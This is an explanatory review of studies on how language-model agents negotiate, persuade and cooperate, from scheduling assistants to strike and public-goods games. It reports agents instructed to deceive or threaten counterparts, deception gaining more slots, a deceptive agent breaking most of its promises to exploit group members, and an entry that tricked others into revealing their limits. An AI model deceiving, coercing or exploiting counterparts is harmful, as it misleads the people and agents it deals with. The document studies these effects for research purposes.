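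Some of the coercion runs partly separate refusing to move from arguing. The researchers forbade the assistant to argue the substance in these runs, and the Claude models rarely made threats. Claude Opus 4.6 threatened in only 17 scheduling runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 4, out of several hundred each, so they mostly just refused to move. Against Gemma, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.40 over its baseline in the coercion runs but only 0.04 in the persuasion runs. Against GPT-5.4 mini, it gained 0.33 and 0.25. Refusing to move was apparently enough to make these two counterparts give in, even without an argument. But the models may have argued despite the ban, and they may have applied pressure in ways other than threats, as they were told to apply it. These runs are therefore only a rough substitute for runs in which an assistant holds its slot and gives no reasons.

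Against Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.35 through the same refusal to move. A set-up mistake also limited the coercion runs to eight messages instead of twelve. All their failures came at that limit, and some of those negotiations might have reached a deal with more time. Their 44.7 percent failure rate is therefore probably too high, and we can't compare it directly with the others.

Deception largely avoided the tradeoff. Even Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up its preferred time in 53 percent of the deception runs, compared with 1 percent of the persuasion runs. It offered a compromise in only 36 percent of the deception runs, which left the first assistant fewer compromises to refuse. Neither assistant could see the other's calendar, so the counterpart could not check false claims about the first assistant's calendar. These results show that the first assistant could have done better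 than it did with honest messages, but only by deceiving its counterpart.

### Being told to persuade and actually persuading

Some assistants told to persuade do not try, and others add false claims that the researchers forbade. Smith and colleagues therefore estimate three different effects.

The effect of the instruction is the difference in outcomes between all the runs that had it and all the baseline runs. The two groups should otherwise be alike, because the researchers decided which runs got the instruction. This number matters to someone deciding whether to give an assistant such an instruction, but it includes runs in which the assistant didn't follow it.

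The effect among clean attempts uses only the runs that went as intended. For persuasion, LLM judges had to find that the assistant argued for its slot, made no false claims and did not later admit to any. The baseline runs had to be free of persuasion, threats and false claims. Selecting runs by what happened during them can bias the estimate. If an assistant invents facts only when the counterpart resists, for example, dropping those runs would also drop the most resistant counterparts and make honest persuasion look more effective than it is.

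The instrumental-variable estimate tries to measure the effect of an attempt without selecting runs. It uses the instruction as a kind of lottery that makes attempts more common:

effect of an attempt = effect of the instruction / rise in the share of runs with an attempt

An attempt at deception here means a false claim, and an attempt at coercion means an explicit threat. If an instruction raises the share of runs with an attempt by 60 percentage points and the average score by 0.30, each additional attempt raises the score by 0.50 on average (0.30 / 0.60), provided that the instruction affects the score only through attempts. This estimate applies to runs in which the assistant makes an attempt if told to and not otherwise.

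| Instruction | Effect of the instruction | Effect among clean attempts | Rise in attempts | Instrumental-variable estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuade | −0.007 | +0.021 | 67.5 points | −0.010 |
| Deceive | +0.282 | +0.273 | 60.1 points | +0.470 |
| Coerce | +0.044 | −0.119 | 42.8 points | +0.102 |

For persuasion, all three estimates are close to zero, so ignored instructions and false claims don't explain the poor result. For coercion, the estimates differ in sign. The clean attempts include almost no runs by the Claude models, which seldom threatened but gained a lot from two of the three counterparts by refusing to concede. The clean attempts may also include many runs in which the counterpart had already refused, since an assistant has more reason to threaten after a refusal.

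The instrumental-variable estimates for deception and coercion are probably too high. In these runs, assistants that didn't try to deceive or coerce improved on the baseline at least as much as those that did, so the instruction must also have worked in some other way, most likely by making assistants hold the slot. The formula attributes that gain to the lies and threats. Some runs counted as honest may also have contained invented reasons, because the judges flagged only claims that the calendars or other records contradicted. Smith and colleagues therefore don't treat these two estimates as effects of the attempts themselves.

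The instrumental-variable estimate based on the persuasion instruction has the same weakness, because that instruction also told assistants to hold their slot. Assistants may have won some meetings with good arguments and lost others through stubbornness, and none of the three estimates would show this.

### Warm and dominant agents

Scheduling leaves little room between winning and compromising, whereas a seller can lower a price a little at a time. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues (2025) held a competition in which 278 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents. In the main round, the agents negotiated the price of a chair and the terms of a rental contract and a job contract. Each agent negotiated with every other agent twice in each scenario, and the agents held 180,098 negotiations over all rounds.

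GPT-4.5 rated the instructions from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and concern for the other side's needs, and for dominance, meaning firmness in pursuing one's own. The researchers then fitted

outcome = β₀ + β₁ × warmth + β₂ × dominance + error

where β₁ and β₂ show how the outcome changes with each rating when the other stays the same.

Across all negotiations, including those that failed, warmer agents claimed more value in price haggling and earned more points from contracts than colder agents did. They also reached more deals. Among completed deals, however, they earned fewer points from contracts. Vaccaro and colleagues conclude that warm agents succeeded by avoiding breakdowns rather than by getting better terms.

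That is plausible, but the comparison among completed deals selects runs by their outcome, much as the clean attempts do. Suppose two sellers each meet ten van buyers, of whom five will pay up to 90 and five only up to 70. The dominant seller insists on 90 and sells five vans, getting 75 percent of the surplus between 60 and 100 on each. The warm seller gets 90 from the same five buyers and accepts 70 from the others, so she averages only 50 percent per completed deal. But she did equally well with the five buyers who bought from both sellers, and better over all ten, averaging 50 percent compared with 37.5. So warm agents may have had lower averages among completed deals partly because they closed the difficult ones.

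Dominant agents earned more in the deals they closed, in both price and contract negotiations. When failed negotiations are also counted, dominance had no significant effect on the points earned from contracts, but it still raised the value claimed in price haggling, so pressing for more gained more than it lost there on average. The price result differs from the scheduling result, perhaps because a firm seller can open high and still come down before the buyer leaves.

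MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes two entries that were both firm but got different results. An agent called The Art of the Deal was told to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents often walked away from it, and it struggled to claim value. Therapist 2.0 was told to build rapport above all, and then to use what it learned to get as much as possible from the deal. It did well both at reaching deals and at claiming value. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant interaction between warmth and dominance, so warmth didn't noticeably change what an agent gained from being firm.

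Warm agents also asked more questions, and questions were associated with more deals. An agent that learns its counterpart's limit can press up to that point and stop. One of the entries that claimed the most value tricked other agents into revealing their limits, and its counterparts were among the least satisfied in the competition.

None of this shows that adding warm language to an agent would improve its results. Participants chose how warm to make their agents, and those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better ones in other respects, which the regression does not adjust for. The competition also rewarded agents for leaving a good impression on their counterparts, so participants had a reason to press less hard than if only their own gains had counted.

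### When a rejected offer costs little

How hard a player should press for more depends on what happens after a refusal. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared players in a game where a refusal did little harm to the proposer. Three players each start with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone. For every other colour, each player has a private value drawn at random between 10 cents and a dollar. The players take turns proposing trades, three times each, and the other two accept or reject. If both accept, one of them is chosen at random to make the trade.

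The researchers had 216 people play and then gave the same starting positions to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a Bayesian agent. The last of these is a program that keeps track of how likely each possible set of private values is. It revises these probabilities after every answer, and proposes the trade with the highest

expected gain = chance that somebody accepts × own gain if they do

Suppose a player values blue chips at 90 cents and knows nothing yet about the others' values. The table shows what the player can expect per blue chip from each of three proposals.

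| Price offered for a blue chip, paid in green chips | Chance that at least one player accepts | Gain if accepted | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 cents | 95% | 10 cents | 9.5 cents |
| 50 cents | 69% | 40 cents | 28 cents |
| 25 cents | 31% | 65 cents | 20 cents |

The generous offer almost always succeeds but earns the least. The middle offer earns the most, although the other parties reject it almost a third of the time. A low rejection rate, like a high deal rate, can therefore be a sign that an agent is giving away too much.

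The Bayesian agents made aggressive proposals, which the others often rejected, but they still achieved 74 to 80 percent of the largest possible total gain, depending on the number of colours. In the three-colour version, language models reached 62 percent and people 59 percent. The models made cautious proposals that gave a lot to the other side, and other models usually accepted them. People proposed trades that looked fairer but were rejected more often.

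These results don't show that language models should simply press harder. A rejection in this game uses up one of nine turns, and the Bayesian agent learns about the others' values from it, whereas a failed scheduling negotiation ends with nothing. Qian and colleagues also never mixed the three kinds of player, so the Bayesian agents met only other Bayesian agents, which accept any trade that leaves them better off, however unequal. People might have rejected the same trades as unfair.

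The score is also the group's total gain, so it doesn't change when one player drives a harder bargain over a trade and another loses the same amount. The Bayesian agents must have scored higher by finding more or better trades, not by taking more from each one. Players only make and answer proposals, so the game tests bargaining without persuasion. Both language models date from 2024, and newer ones may propose different trades.

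### Changing the cost of no deal

In general, pressing pays when

extra successes × (1 − c) > extra failures × (c − d)

where c is the value of the compromise, d is the value of no deal, and a full success is worth 1. In the scheduling test, the persuasion instruction added 33.6 points of successes and 34.9 points of failures. With c at 0.5 and d at 0, the two sides are 0.168 and 0.175. If the leaders could still meet the next day, and this were worth 0.25, the right-hand side would fall to 0.087 and pressing would pay. If missing the meeting cost the first leader an important client, so that d was −0.5, it would rise to 0.349 and pressing would be a clear mistake.

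These figures assume that the assistants behave the same way however much their leaders lose when no meeting is scheduled. Researchers could test this by keeping the same two models and calendars, telling the persuader how much its leader would lose without a meeting, and changing only that amount between runs. A persuader that weighs the risk should accept more compromises as the potential loss grows. If about 35 percent of runs still ended without a meeting at every level of loss, the persuader would be following the instruction to hold its slot without considering that loss.

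*LLM Rationalis?* (2025) suggests that models may not adjust their bargaining to their leverage. It compared how people and four language models bargained in settings that included six with unequal power. People adapted to the situation, while the models took extreme positions within the range of possible agreements regardless of their leverage. But leverage depends on both sides' alternatives, so a test of this would have to vary separately what each side loses if they fail to agree.

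The counterpart's losses from a failed agreement may matter just as much. In Walsh, *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers behind the competition, suggests that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating even if treated coldly. By the same reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 might give up its preferred time more often if missing the meeting would badly hurt its own leader, and a persuader would then win more slots with the same messages.

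The test should also separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of refusing to compromise. It needs four kinds of run, in which the assistant either gives reasons or only names its preferred slot, and either must hold to that slot or may compromise. Both assistants should know how many messages remain. If giving reasons led to more meetings at the preferred time without more failed agreements, the arguments themselves would be useful. If only refusing to compromise made a difference, persuasion would explain little of the 36.3 percent success rate.

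## Whether persuading one counterpart carries over to moving a group

Tests with one counterpart can mislead us about groups, because a group's result depends on how many members agree and because members influence one another. For example, if a strike needs three of four colleagues, an organiser who wins over one has not yet gained anything, and the first two to join only lose wages until a third does.

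### How a threshold changes the score

In a threshold game, as *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) defines it, everyone gets the benefit if at least a set number of players cooperate, and any further cooperators add nothing. Suppose the organiser needs three of four colleagues, and each joins with probability p, whatever the others do. Then

success = 4p³(1 − p) + p⁴

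where the first term is the chance that exactly three join and the second the chance that all four do. In every row of the table, a persuader raises each colleague's chance of joining by the same 10 points.

| Chance that each colleague joins | Chance that the strike succeeds | Gain in success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% → 20% | 0.4% → 2.7% | 2 points |
| 40% → 50% | 18% → 31% | 13 points |
| 60% → 70% | 48% → 65% | 18 points |
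| 80% → 90% | 82% → 95% | 13 points |

If a researcher ran 100 strikes under the conditions of the first row and recorded only whether each succeeded, successes would rise from none or one to about three, which could easily be chance. Recording each colleague's choice would show that the number who joined doubled, from about 40 to about 80 out of 400. An outcome score for a strike, such as the one in the Concordia Contest, can therefore hide a real persuasive gain or exaggerate it.

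*AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas* (Møller, Galdeman and colleagues, 2026) shows the exaggeration in an experiment with 1,283 people, who played a five-round game, mostly in groups of five. Each player received ten tokens per round, and the group had to contribute an average of six per player to prevent an imaginary flood. If it fell short, there was an 80 percent chance that everyone lost the tokens they had kept. In some games, an AI assistant talked privately with each player between a first pledge and the final decision.

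| What each player received | Average contribution | Targets met, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.30 | 3.75 |
| A fixed message in favour of contributing | 6.35 | 3.76 |
| An assistant arguing for more | 6.62 | 4.29 |
| The same, adapted to the player's values | 6.57 | 4.20 |
| An assistant arguing for less | 5.62 | 2.54 |
| The same, adapted to the player's values | 5.41 | 2.04 |

The last assistant lowered contributions by 14 percent and reduced the number of targets met by 46 percent. Players without an assistant were already giving only slightly more than the group needed, so small changes in contributions often decided whether a group met its target. Players who saw the fixed message could also revise their pledges, but they did no better than players who received nothing, so the chance to reconsider doesn't explain the assistants' effects.

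The assistants that argued for contributing less had a larger effect, and it lasted through the game, while the effect of arguing for more faded after the first few rounds. Part of the difference in size may be because the selfish assistants usually suggested giving two or three tokens less, while the cooperative ones suggested giving about one token more. Because every player in a group had the same kind of assistant, the experiment can't show whether persuading one member would have moved the others.

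### When members respond to one another

Colleagues rarely decide independently. At the extreme, all four might copy the same respected colleague, so that either everyone joins or nobody does. The strike then succeeds with probability p. If p is 20 percent, this is far higher than the 2.7 percent chance under independence, but if p is 80 percent, copying makes almost no difference.

Conditional cooperation, where people are willing to contribute as long as enough others do, is less extreme. Suppose Ana will strike if the organiser persuades her, Ben if one colleague is striking, Carla if two are, and Dev if three are. Persuading Ana is enough to bring out all four. But if Ben, like Carla, needs two colleagues to be striking, Ana strikes alone. The organiser made the same argument to Ana in both cases, and a test with her alone would score it the same.

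Some language-model groups seem to behave like this. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun and colleagues, 2026), five agents each receive 20 tokens per round and decide how many to put into a pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally, so an agent gets back 0.32 of each token it contributes. Groups of five Qwen Plus agents contributed nothing when they couldn't communicate. When they could, they contributed something 62 percent of the time. Cooperation stayed at 99.5 percent when a single Qwen was grouped with four Claude Sonnet 4.5 agents. But when a group contained both Qwen and Grok 3 and nobody had the power to punish, both drifted towards giving nothing.

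These figures are rough because any contribution above zero counted as cooperation and the researchers ran each set-up only five times. Groups of Gemini agents without messages cooperated 96 percent of the time in one experiment and 55.5 percent in another with apparently the same set-up. The contrast between one uncooperative agent and two is suggestive, but differences of 10 or 20 percentage points in this study may mean little.

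In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) found agents that gave less when others gave more, the opposite of conditional cooperation. Six players each had 40 units and could contribute 0, 2 or 4 to a pool in each of ten rounds, without exchanging messages. If the pool ended below 120, they risked losing what they had kept. Qwen3-235B contributed about 30 units when grouped with five programs that never contributed, but about 20 when grouped with five that always contributed the maximum. Telling such an agent that others are contributing might make it give less.

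In the same study, groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target by paying 2 units each per round. When Qwen3-235B replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually stopped paying in the last round. One more payment of 2 units would typically have been enough. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 or Grok 4.20 paid more than they needed to, so they could reach the target without that payment. A persuader that got Qwen to make its last payment would therefore look very effective in the Gemini group but seem to have no effect in the others.

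### How opinions spread through a group

In a group, somebody who has heard an argument can pass it on. *Belief Cascades Drive Persuasion in LLM Agent Networks* measured this with 4,400 simulated discussions on five networks of 18 to 42 agents. All agents in a discussion used the same model, which was one of four, the newest from 2025. They could post, comment, repost and like for ten rounds. One agent had instructions to promote one of 55 policy statements, and in half the discussions a second agent had instructions to oppose it.

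For every agent and round, the researchers counted how many of a persuader's posts the agent saw directly. They separately counted how often it saw the persuader's position relayed by an agent that had no instruction to persuade but currently agreed. They then fitted

change in belief = α + Σ β × number of exposures of each kind + error

where belief runs from 0 for full opposition to 1 for full support, and each β is the change that goes with one more exposure. The table gives the estimates for discussions with two opposing persuaders.

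| Model | Supporter's post, direct | Opponent's post, direct | Supporter's position, relayed | Opponent's position, relayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.0055 | −0.0069 | −0.0003 | −0.0017 |
| GPT-4.1 | +0.0042 | −0.0055 | +0.0004 | −0.0022 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.0025 | −0.0037 | +0.0005 | −0.0004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.0031 | −0.0050 | +0.0002 | −0.0053 |

The shift per message is small, but agents saw about 50 direct posts from each side. Over ten rounds, the direct posts add up to a shift of 0.16 to 0.26 towards the supporter and 0.22 to 0.32 towards the opponent. Relays of the opponent's position add another 0.015 to 0.053. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, a relayed message from the opponent's side was associated with as large a shift as a direct one. A test with one persuader and one counterpart cannot measure the influence of relays, because it has no third agent to relay messages.

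These associations may not be causal, because an agent's place in the network determined both its starting opinion and which posts it saw. When there was only one persuader, the estimates were close to zero, although 53 percent of the GPT-4o agents ended up on the persuader's side after moving at least 0.10 towards it. The number of posts they saw evidently didn't explain how far they moved. Perhaps the first few posts caused most of the movement, or perhaps the agents were drifting away from the opinions the researchers had assigned them.

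The agents seldom said they had changed their minds. Only 0.18 percent of the messages from agents without a persuasive role stated a reversal, and 12.4 percent softened an earlier position, but belief probes detected much more change. Such silence would harm a strike, because if Ana privately decides to strike but tells nobody, Ben has no reason to follow. Agents also don't always do what they say they will. In the study by Seyedin and colleagues, Qwen broke about a fifth of its promises to contribute when all channels were open. Private beliefs and public messages are therefore not reliable substitutes for recording what each member does.

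Agents in these networks never had to act on their opinions, but the 16 voters in *ElecTwit* (Bao, 2026) had to vote in elections between two candidates who campaigned on a simulated social network. Six elections used the same set of randomly generated political views and personalities and rotated the models that played the candidates. Gemini 2.5 Flash won all four of its elections, GPT-4.1-mini won two of four, and Claude 3.5 Haiku lost all four. But when Gemini and GPT-4.1-mini met in six elections with different views and personalities, each won two and two were ties.

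The apparent ranking may thus have been specific to one electorate, or it could have been luck, since there were only 11 elections in total. The simulation also invented scandals about whichever candidate was leading, which would tend to even out the results. Bao counted 125,254 uses of persuasion techniques but notes that a model's count mostly reflects how much it posted. *Among Them* (Idziejczak and colleagues, 2025), an early study with older models, found that players who used more persuasive phrases won somewhat fewer games of finding a hidden impostor. The phrases may not have caused the losses, because players under suspicion have more to explain.

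### Groups with and without messages

*Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (Madmoun and Lahlou, 2025) compares a four-player stag hunt with and without messages. In this game, cooperating is the best choice if the others cooperate too. Groups of four different models never cooperated without messages, but cooperation rose to 96.7 percent when each agent could first send a single word.

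One word can't contain much of an argument, so the agents apparently needed only to learn what the others intended to do. If colleagues are all willing to strike together, an organiser may persuade more of them by circulating a list of who will join than by giving a speech.

Talk had less effect when each agent could gain by letting the others contribute. Madmoun and Lahlou also ran a ten-round pool game in which players could give up some of their own payoff to punish one another.

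| Multiplier applied to the pool | Messages | Share contributed | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | No | 48% | 184.4 |
| 1.6 | Yes | 71% | 127.5 |
| 4.0 | No | 55% | 457.9 |
| 4.0 | Yes | 100% | 480.0 |

With the lower multiplier, messages made agents contribute more but earn less. Madmoun and Lahlou explain that agents who signalled cooperation became targets for exploitation and punishment. Had the study measured only contributions, the messages would have appeared to work. With the higher multiplier, agents had little incentive to keep their tokens. If four players share the pool equally, as is usual in such games, a contributed token returns 0.4 tokens to its owner at the lower multiplier and a full token at the higher one.

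Cooperation also depends on who can read the messages. Across the six models tested by Seyedin and colleagues, it averaged 59 percent without messages, 92 percent with public messages and 70 percent with private ones. For Gemini, cooperation was lower with private messages alone (31.5 percent) than with no messages (55.5 percent). Only public messages let every agent see what the others have heard. A test with a single counterpart is closer to the private condition, so it may underrate a persuader that is good at addressing a whole group.

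The closest comparison of pairs and groups is *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026). The researchers gave one small model, Gemma 3 12B, a neutral, benevolent or deceptive character and had it play a two-player game and a four-player game, with and without messages.

The two-player game was a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better in any one round by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Messages helped honest players recover from accidental defections. The deceptive player broke 84 percent of its promises to cooperate, so its partners stopped cooperating and both sides did badly.

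In the four-player game, each agent either harvested apples or cleaned up pollution that would otherwise destroy the harvest. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 per round when the agents couldn't exchange messages and 7.13 when they could, while the other three agents' average fell from 2.14 to 1.38. The deceptive agent often promised to clean and then harvested. The others couldn't stop cleaning without also harming themselves. Lying therefore helped the agent in a group, although it had failed against one partner.

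Honest messages worked better in pairs than in groups. In two kinds of group without a deceptive agent, total earnings fell slightly when messages were allowed, from 9.38 to 8.38 and from 9.19 to 8.67, because too many agents cleaned and left apples unpicked. However, the pair and group games differ in their rules as well as in the number of players. A two-player version of the apple game would show which of these differences explains the result.

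### Argument or incentive

An organiser can also change what colleagues gain or lose by striking, for example through strike pay. *CoopEval*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), compared several ways of changing the rules so that cooperating serves each agent's own interest. Six models played four games, three with two players and one with three. In the table, 0 is the payoff when everybody defects and 1 is the payoff when everybody cooperates. For the last column, the researchers simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common.

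| Rule added to the game | Average payoff | Payoff after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| New partners, with their own and earlier partners' records | 0.23 | – |
| New partners, with only their own records | 0.32 | – |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| A mediator that agents can let decide for them | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts with payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

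A contract can remove the need for players to trust each other or be persuaded that the others will contribute. In the three-player game, refusing to contribute always gains a player 0.5. If a contract makes anyone who refuses pay 0.3 to each of the other two, refusing costs 0.6 and gains 0.5, so contributing is better whatever the others choose.

The agents still had to agree on a contract. Each proposed one, the group voted, and the players decided whether to accept the winner. In the three-player game, 94 percent of the proposals made contributing at least as good as refusing in every case. But the agents couldn't discuss the proposals freely, so *CoopEval* doesn't show whether contracts work better than arguments. Its ranking is also based mostly on pairs. The drop from 0.59 with a fixed partner to 0.32 or less with changing partners also suggests that behaviour towards one counterpart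 may not carry over to a population.

The evidence that punishment increases cooperation is confounded by messaging. Seyedin and colleagues report that Grok's cooperation rose from 16 to 100 percent once a manager could punish it, but the groups with a manager could also send messages, and the comparison groups could not. In another experiment, messages without a manager brought Grok's cooperation to 95 percent. Qwen's cooperation reached 62 percent with messages alone and 56 to 76 percent with a manager, so messages may account for most of the increase.

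In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested whether a shared rule can sustain cooperation. Their agents harvested from a common stock that regrew each round, and a run ended when the stock collapsed or an agent starved. In some runs, agents proposed rules in plain language and voted for one. In others, they could learn from peers who had done well.

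Runs lasted 16.2 rounds on average with neither feature, 17.6 with only learning from peers and 27.1 with only the voted rule. The reported averages imply about 23 rounds with both, so copying successful peers may have reduced the rule's benefit. That benefit also varied by model. With only the voted rule, groups of GPT-4o lasted 16.7 rounds, while groups of the other two models averaged 32.3.

The effect of the rule the agents voted for can't be attributed to words alone. The rule itself paid nobody, but the agents could punish one another, and the rule specified what to punish. The researchers removed punishment only in simulations with simple programs, where cooperation then collapsed faster. Running the language-model version with the vote but no punishment would show how much the rule affects cooperation by itself.

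### The same persuaders in pairs and in groups

None of these studies tests the same persuaders on the same decision, first with one counterpart and then with a group. The strike would suit such a test. In the pair runs, the persuader would talk to one colleague, and programs with known chances of joining would play the other three. In the group runs, language-model agents would play all four colleagues. The wages, strike pay and threshold would stay the same, and every colleague would choose privately whether to join.

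The pair runs then give a prediction for the group. Suppose a persuader raises one colleague's chance of joining from 20 percent in the baseline runs to 50 percent. If colleagues decide independently, the group's success rate should rise from 2.7 to 31 percent. If half the colleagues join in the group runs but the strike succeeds 50 percent of the time rather than 31, they are following one another. If only 30 percent join, the persuader is less effective in front of a group, and independent decisions would give a success rate of 8 percent. Recording only whether the strike succeeded would not distinguish these explanations.

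To probe beliefs, experimenters should ask each colleague whether a strike would be worthwhile and how many others will join. A good argument about wages should change the first answer, while news of who has signed up should change the second. In some runs, experimenters should let the persuader report only the names of those who have joined, and in others they should raise the strike pay without any message. The persuader should address colleagues privately in some runs and all together in others.

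*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* lets agents see all messages before anyone acts, so nobody gains from speaking last. This safeguard would be useful in runs where colleagues can also write to one another. The paper ran 100 pairs for each combination of model, game and setting. With 100 strikes per persuader, a success rate of 31 percent would have a margin of error of about 9 points, small enough to detect large differences between persuaders. If persuaders ranked the same in pairs and in groups, the much cheaper pair tests would be enough to choose an organiser.
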